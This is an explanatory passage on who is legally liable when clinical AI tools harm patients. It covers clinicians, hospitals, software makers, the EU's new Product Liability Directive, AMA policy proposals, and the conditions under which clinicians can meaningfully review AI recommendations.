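A patient who sues a clinician for malpractice generally has to show that the clinician's care fell below the accepted standard and caused an injury. Human review makes such a claim easier because a named person has approved the recommendation. Giorgetti and colleagues expect clinicians to bear a larger share of responsibility the more they are involved in the decision. If software acts alone, there may be no approval to criticise, and the patient would have to challenge an earlier choice. With the insulin app UpDoc, for example, that might be the clinician's choice of maximum dose.

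The accepted standard of care also changes. Doctors follow guidelines partly to lower their legal risk, and Giorgetti and colleagues expect them to rely increasingly on AI to digest them. If most endocrinologists use a thyroid tool and find it reliable, a doctor who ignores it will need a better explanation than she would today.

A hospital is often liable for its employees' mistakes, and it can also be negligent itself, for example by choosing a tool that nobody has tested on patients like its own, setting a poor alert threshold or failing to notice that the tool has become less accurate. A hospital still using Epic's first sepsis model would have to justify doing so, because the model's weaknesses have been public since 2021.

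A hospital's defence that a doctor reviewed the recommendation and made an independent decision is weak if the hospital made proper review impossible. Giorgetti and colleagues imagine a clinic that buys an accurate, time-saving tool, reduces its doctors' role to checking the output, and then gives them more patients because checking is quick. Most of the doctors would probably come to accept whatever the software suggests. A doctor who approves a wrong recommendation there has made a mistake, but the clinic has arranged the work in a way that made such a mistake inevitable.

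The third route is a product liability claim against the maker, in which the patient must show that a defect in the product caused the injury. Leaving the decision to a doctor gives the maker a useful defence, because the doctor could have rejected the recommendation. Under the "learned intermediary" rule in American law, the maker of a drug or medical device can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors. A company that discloses in its manual that its thyroid tool often mistakes cysts for cancer might therefore defeat a claim about inadequate warnings, even if few doctors read the manual. The rule doesn't excuse a defective design. American courts have disagreed about whether software by itself counts as a product.

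Lawsuits over TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, show how hard it can be to find the cause of an injury. The system shows surgeons where their instruments are inside the patient's head, and in 2021 its maker, Acclarent, announced AI features that identify anatomy and suggest a path. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة* ("When medical AI reaches the court"), two patients sued over strokes after operations in 2022 and 2023 that injured a carotid artery, which supplies the brain. One alleges that the system misled the surgeon about where the instruments were. Acclarent's owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no evidence linking the AI to the injuries.

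The surgeons moved the instruments themselves, so a human was in the loop throughout. If the displayed position was wrong, the fault could lie in the AI, in the tracking of the instruments or in the way staff set up the system. A patient can hardly tell which of these was responsible without the company's documents. On September 21, 2026, a Texas appeals court rejected Acclarent's petition over the disclosure of redacted material but did not decide whether the product caused any injury.

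A court can also find several parties liable for the same harm. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full amount from any one of them, who then has to recover the others' shares. Suppose the damages are $1 million, and a court assigns 20% of the fault to the doctor, 30% to the hospital and 50% to a software start-up. If the patient collects everything from the hospital and the start-up has gone bankrupt without insurance, the hospital might recover only the doctor's $200,000 and end up paying $800,000. Not every legal system works this way, and many American states limit the rule.

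### The new European rules on defective software

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, will govern makers' liability for products marketed from December 9, 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive. The new law expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on a hospital's computers or the maker's servers. Patients still have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury, but not that the maker was careless.

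Few patients could prove on their own that a machine learning model was defective. If a patient presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. Once the AI Act's oversight duties begin for medical devices in 2028, a screen that makes proper review impossible might therefore help a patient win compensation. When a case is so technical that proof is excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

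The directive also limits the defence that a doctor had the final say. If a defect and another person's mistake together caused the injury, the mistake doesn't reduce what the company owes the patient. In the apixaban example, the company couldn't cut the patient's compensation by pointing to the doctor's signature, though national law might let it recover part of the money from the doctor or the hospital.

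The company could still argue that its software wasn't defective, because a drafted order is safe enough if a doctor checks it. But courts have to consider reasonably foreseeable use, and a company can easily foresee that some busy doctors will sign orders without reading them.

The directive leaves negligence by doctors and hospitals to each country's own law. The European Commission proposed separate rules to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew them in 2025. A European patient may therefore find it easier to get evidence about the software than about how the hospital used it.

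### Blame without the power to prevent harm

The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before anyone acts on them. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that having a "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors, making clinicians the "final guarantors" of a system's safety. It also assumes that people already short of time can reliably catch the errors of software whose workings they can't see. The Pakistani trial with planted errors is a good reason to doubt that assumption.

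The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they could do little to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Giorgetti and colleagues cite a related phrase from Elish and Tim Hwang, "liability sponge", and add that a doctor's liability can shield the hospital as well as the software's designers.

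In a *Lancet* viewpoint summarised by Pakenham-Walsh, Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that AI can amplify existing inequalities on a huge scale and that a lone reviewer will miss some of the harm. They propose treating AI output as one contribution to a clinical discussion, giving community-owned bodies the power to suspend harmful systems, and moving liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and use the tools.

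Moving liability to organisations is the most practical of these proposals, because hospitals and companies can change a threshold or redesign a screen. Letting communities suspend a system raises harder questions, such as who would sit on the board and how quickly it could act. Treating AI as one opinion among several would do little to help a doctor who has two minutes to decide and nobody to discuss the case with.

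The charge that doctors take the blame for other people's failures also fits some cases better than others. The endocrinologist held the ultrasound probe and saw the nodule, so she had a real chance to decide correctly. The doctor who signed for apixaban could have looked up the patient's weight, but the software gave her no reason to. A doctor has almost no chance when neither she nor the patient's chart has a needed fact, such as advice a specialist gave by phone.

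### What a clinician can reasonably answer for

There are good reasons for the clinician to keep some responsibility. She can examine the patient, ask what he wants and notice when the data don't fit. If she could never be liable, she would have less reason to check the AI's recommendation. Her responsibility also gives the patient someone to ask for an explanation. According to TechTarget, the framework from the American Medical Association (AMA) and the Digital Medicine Society makes physicians ultimately responsible for decisions that reflect a patient's goals and circumstances. Even Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, emphasises human sign-off in its AI framework.

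In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, the legal scholar Nicholson Price (2026) divides the oversight of medical AI into three levels, separating what a clinician can do from what others should do. Regulators and national accreditation labs can judge whether a product works in general. A hospital has to judge whether it works in its own setting. The clinician is left to decide whether it works for the patient in front of her. Price considers this last task a heavy burden and cites a growing body of research showing that clinicians are poorly prepared for it. Price writes that the idea that final responsibility belongs to the physician "poorly reflects the reality of modern medical technology and ...".

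In the thyroid example, the doctor can see the shape of the nodule and may learn that the patient has had it unchanged for ten years. She can't tell from one scan that the tool has been calling too many cysts suspicious since the hospital bought a new ultrasound machine, though someone comparing hundreds of scans could. It seems fair to hold her responsible for ignoring the patient's history, but not for missing a pattern that only the hospital or the company could see.

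In The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), Price recommends that hospitals and regulators give clinicians clear and limited oversight roles for now, backed by training and continued monitoring of the AI. In the longer term, Price wants regulators to evaluate some systems as independent tools that can work without constant supervision. Clinics with few doctors would benefit most, because requiring a doctor to check everything can leave patients with neither the doctor nor the AI. But if a clinician no longer checks each output, the company and the clinic have to answer for more of the errors.

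### Whom the public blames

Two experiments published in 2026 suggest that whether a doctor's involvement softens the public's reaction to a mistake depends on the kind of involvement. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* summarises the results.

In the first experiment, the researchers attributed a harmful event at a hospital to an AI system, a human doctor or both. Participants held the hospital more responsible and were more likely to pursue legal action when AI was involved than when only a doctor was.

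The second experiment varied the way the doctor and the AI worked together:

| Arrangement | What the AI did | What the doctor did |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Performed the main task | Had a limited oversight role |
| Sequential | Produced an output first | Reviewed it or built on it |
| Interactive | Gave input during the assessment | Combined it with an independent assessment |

Participants held the hospital significantly less responsible, and said they were less likely to complain, under the interactive arrangement, which is closer to having doctors reach their own view and then compare it with the AI's. Most drafted notes and prepared orders are sequential by this definition, since the doctor begins with the software's version. A doctor's signature on them may therefore protect a hospital's reputation less than its managers hope.

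The researchers suggest that hospitals could present AI as part of a collaborative process. That would be misleading if the doctor spent only two seconds on the decision. If the hospital kept a record of the approval, a patient's lawyer could also find out how long the order had been on the screen. The experiments measured what people say they would do. Their summary covers blame towards the hospital, but not how people would divide blame between the doctor and the software company.

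### What hospital staff think

*Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* (Nouis, Uren and Jariwala, 2025) reports interviews with 40 people at one National Health Service trust in the English West Midlands: 28 clinicians, six AI developers and six administrators. Of the 40, 28 (70%) thought clinicians should bear primary responsibility for patient outcomes, and 23 (57.5%) thought accountability should be partly shared with developers or the institution. The two groups total 51, so at least 11 people held both views. The views are compatible because a doctor can accept responsibility for her decision and still expect the company to answer for faulty software.

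One doctor who signs treatment orders asked "how much of that blame falls on the developers" if the AI's advice is wrong. Another worried that patients would blame the doctor if an imaging tool wrongly recommended invasive tests. A developer wanted an agreed procedure for deciding whether a user's mistake or a fault in the algorithm had caused a patient to be wrongly prioritised.

An administrator told Nouis and colleagues that the hospital logs every recommendation and whether staff follow it, then investigates both the algorithm and its users if errors recur. Such a log could protect a doctor by showing that others had made the same mistake with the same tool. But clinicians worried that the trust's process for investigating serious incidents didn't include the AI logs. Investigators might then see the doctor's decision without the recommendation that led to it.

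The study covers a single trust, and 17 of the 28 clinicians worked in laboratory roles. Only six were doctors and two were nurses, so the interviews are weak evidence of how ward staff in general see the problem.

### The AMA's proposals for American law

In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, physicians ranked a clear liability framework first among the regulatory actions that would build their trust in AI. In late October, the AMA published a brief that gives physicians, developers and healthcare organizations separate responsibilities (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) adds that the brief criticizes vendors' indemnification clauses. Such a clause might require a hospital to cover a company's legal costs even when the company's software was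 at fault.

The AMA's House of Delegates adopted a more protective policy on November 9. According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, the AMA will seek laws under which physicians would not be liable for not using an AI tool or for rejecting its advice. If a defective product harms a patient, the AMA wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor to be liable instead of the physician. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *Docs' AI angst*, report that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires a particular product and this leads to a harmful error, the AMA wants that organisation to be responsible.

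The protection for declining advice would help the endocrinologist who overrides a warning for good reasons and turns out to be wrong. It could also reduce unnecessary biopsies, because she would not have to order one to protect herself. But the AMA also wants to protect physicians whose patients are injured by a tool they used as intended. If legislators adopted both protections without conditions, a doctor might escape liability whether she accepted or rejected the recommendation, even if she hadn't examined the nodule properly. A better law would protect doctors who have good reasons to disagree with the AI and leave careless doctors subject to ordinary malpractice rules.

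The AMA represents doctors, so it predictably wants others to pay. Its proposals are not yet law, but the insurance it demands would also help patients, who gain little from a right to sue a company with no money. Disclosing performance data would help doctors decide when to reject a recommendation.

State medical boards license physicians and can discipline them even if no one sues. On November 12, the AMA and the Federation of State Medical Boards released a report from a joint forum on AI. It sets out priorities for modernising oversight, addressing liability and preparing the workforce (cfelixcpa, 2026, *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI*). In early October, the federation had convened a workgroup to begin developing recommendations for boards (KFF, 2026, *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care*). The recommendations will be voluntary,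 but if boards adopt them, they could shape what counts as adequate review before many cases reach a court.

### Conditions for holding someone accountable

According to Kallur's summary, the AMA's October framework for AI agents recommends assigning accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. This is a sensible test for any tool that leaves the decision to clinicians. It also fits Duke Health's four conditions for meaningful oversight, which concern the reviewer's knowledge, time, authority and ability to intervene. A hospital that doesn't give clinicians these things has a weak case for blaming them.

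Clinicians need the authority to refuse a recommendation without being penalized. KFF reports that California enacted a law in 2026 requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use clinical AI. A hospital could formally comply and still discourage refusals, for example by asking for a written reason only when a doctor rejects a recommendation. Reviewing a sample of both acceptances and refusals would be fairer, because an unjustified acceptance can do as much harm as an unjustified refusal.

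If a doctor receives 60 AI drafts in a shift and needs two minutes to check each one, checking them all takes two hours. A hospital that allows her 20 minutes has in effect decided that she will check only about ten of them properly. It should accept most of the responsibility for errors in the other 50, or send her fewer drafts.

Clinicians need to see the evidence for a recommendation before they approve it, including the source of a suggested dose and the facts about the patient that affect it. After an injury, the patient and the clinician both need the software's logs and the recommendation as it appeared on the screen. A hospital should secure access to these records in its contract with the vendor, because it may be too late to negotiate once the hospital and the vendor are blaming each other.

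Finally, someone staff know by name has to be responsible for monitoring the tool, with a deputy to cover holidays. For the thyroid tool, this person would track how often biopsies of flagged nodules find cancer, compare the results across ultrasound machines and patient groups, and collect reports from doctors who disagreed with the software. The person responsible also needs the authority to switch the tool off if flagged nodules keep turning out to be cysts.
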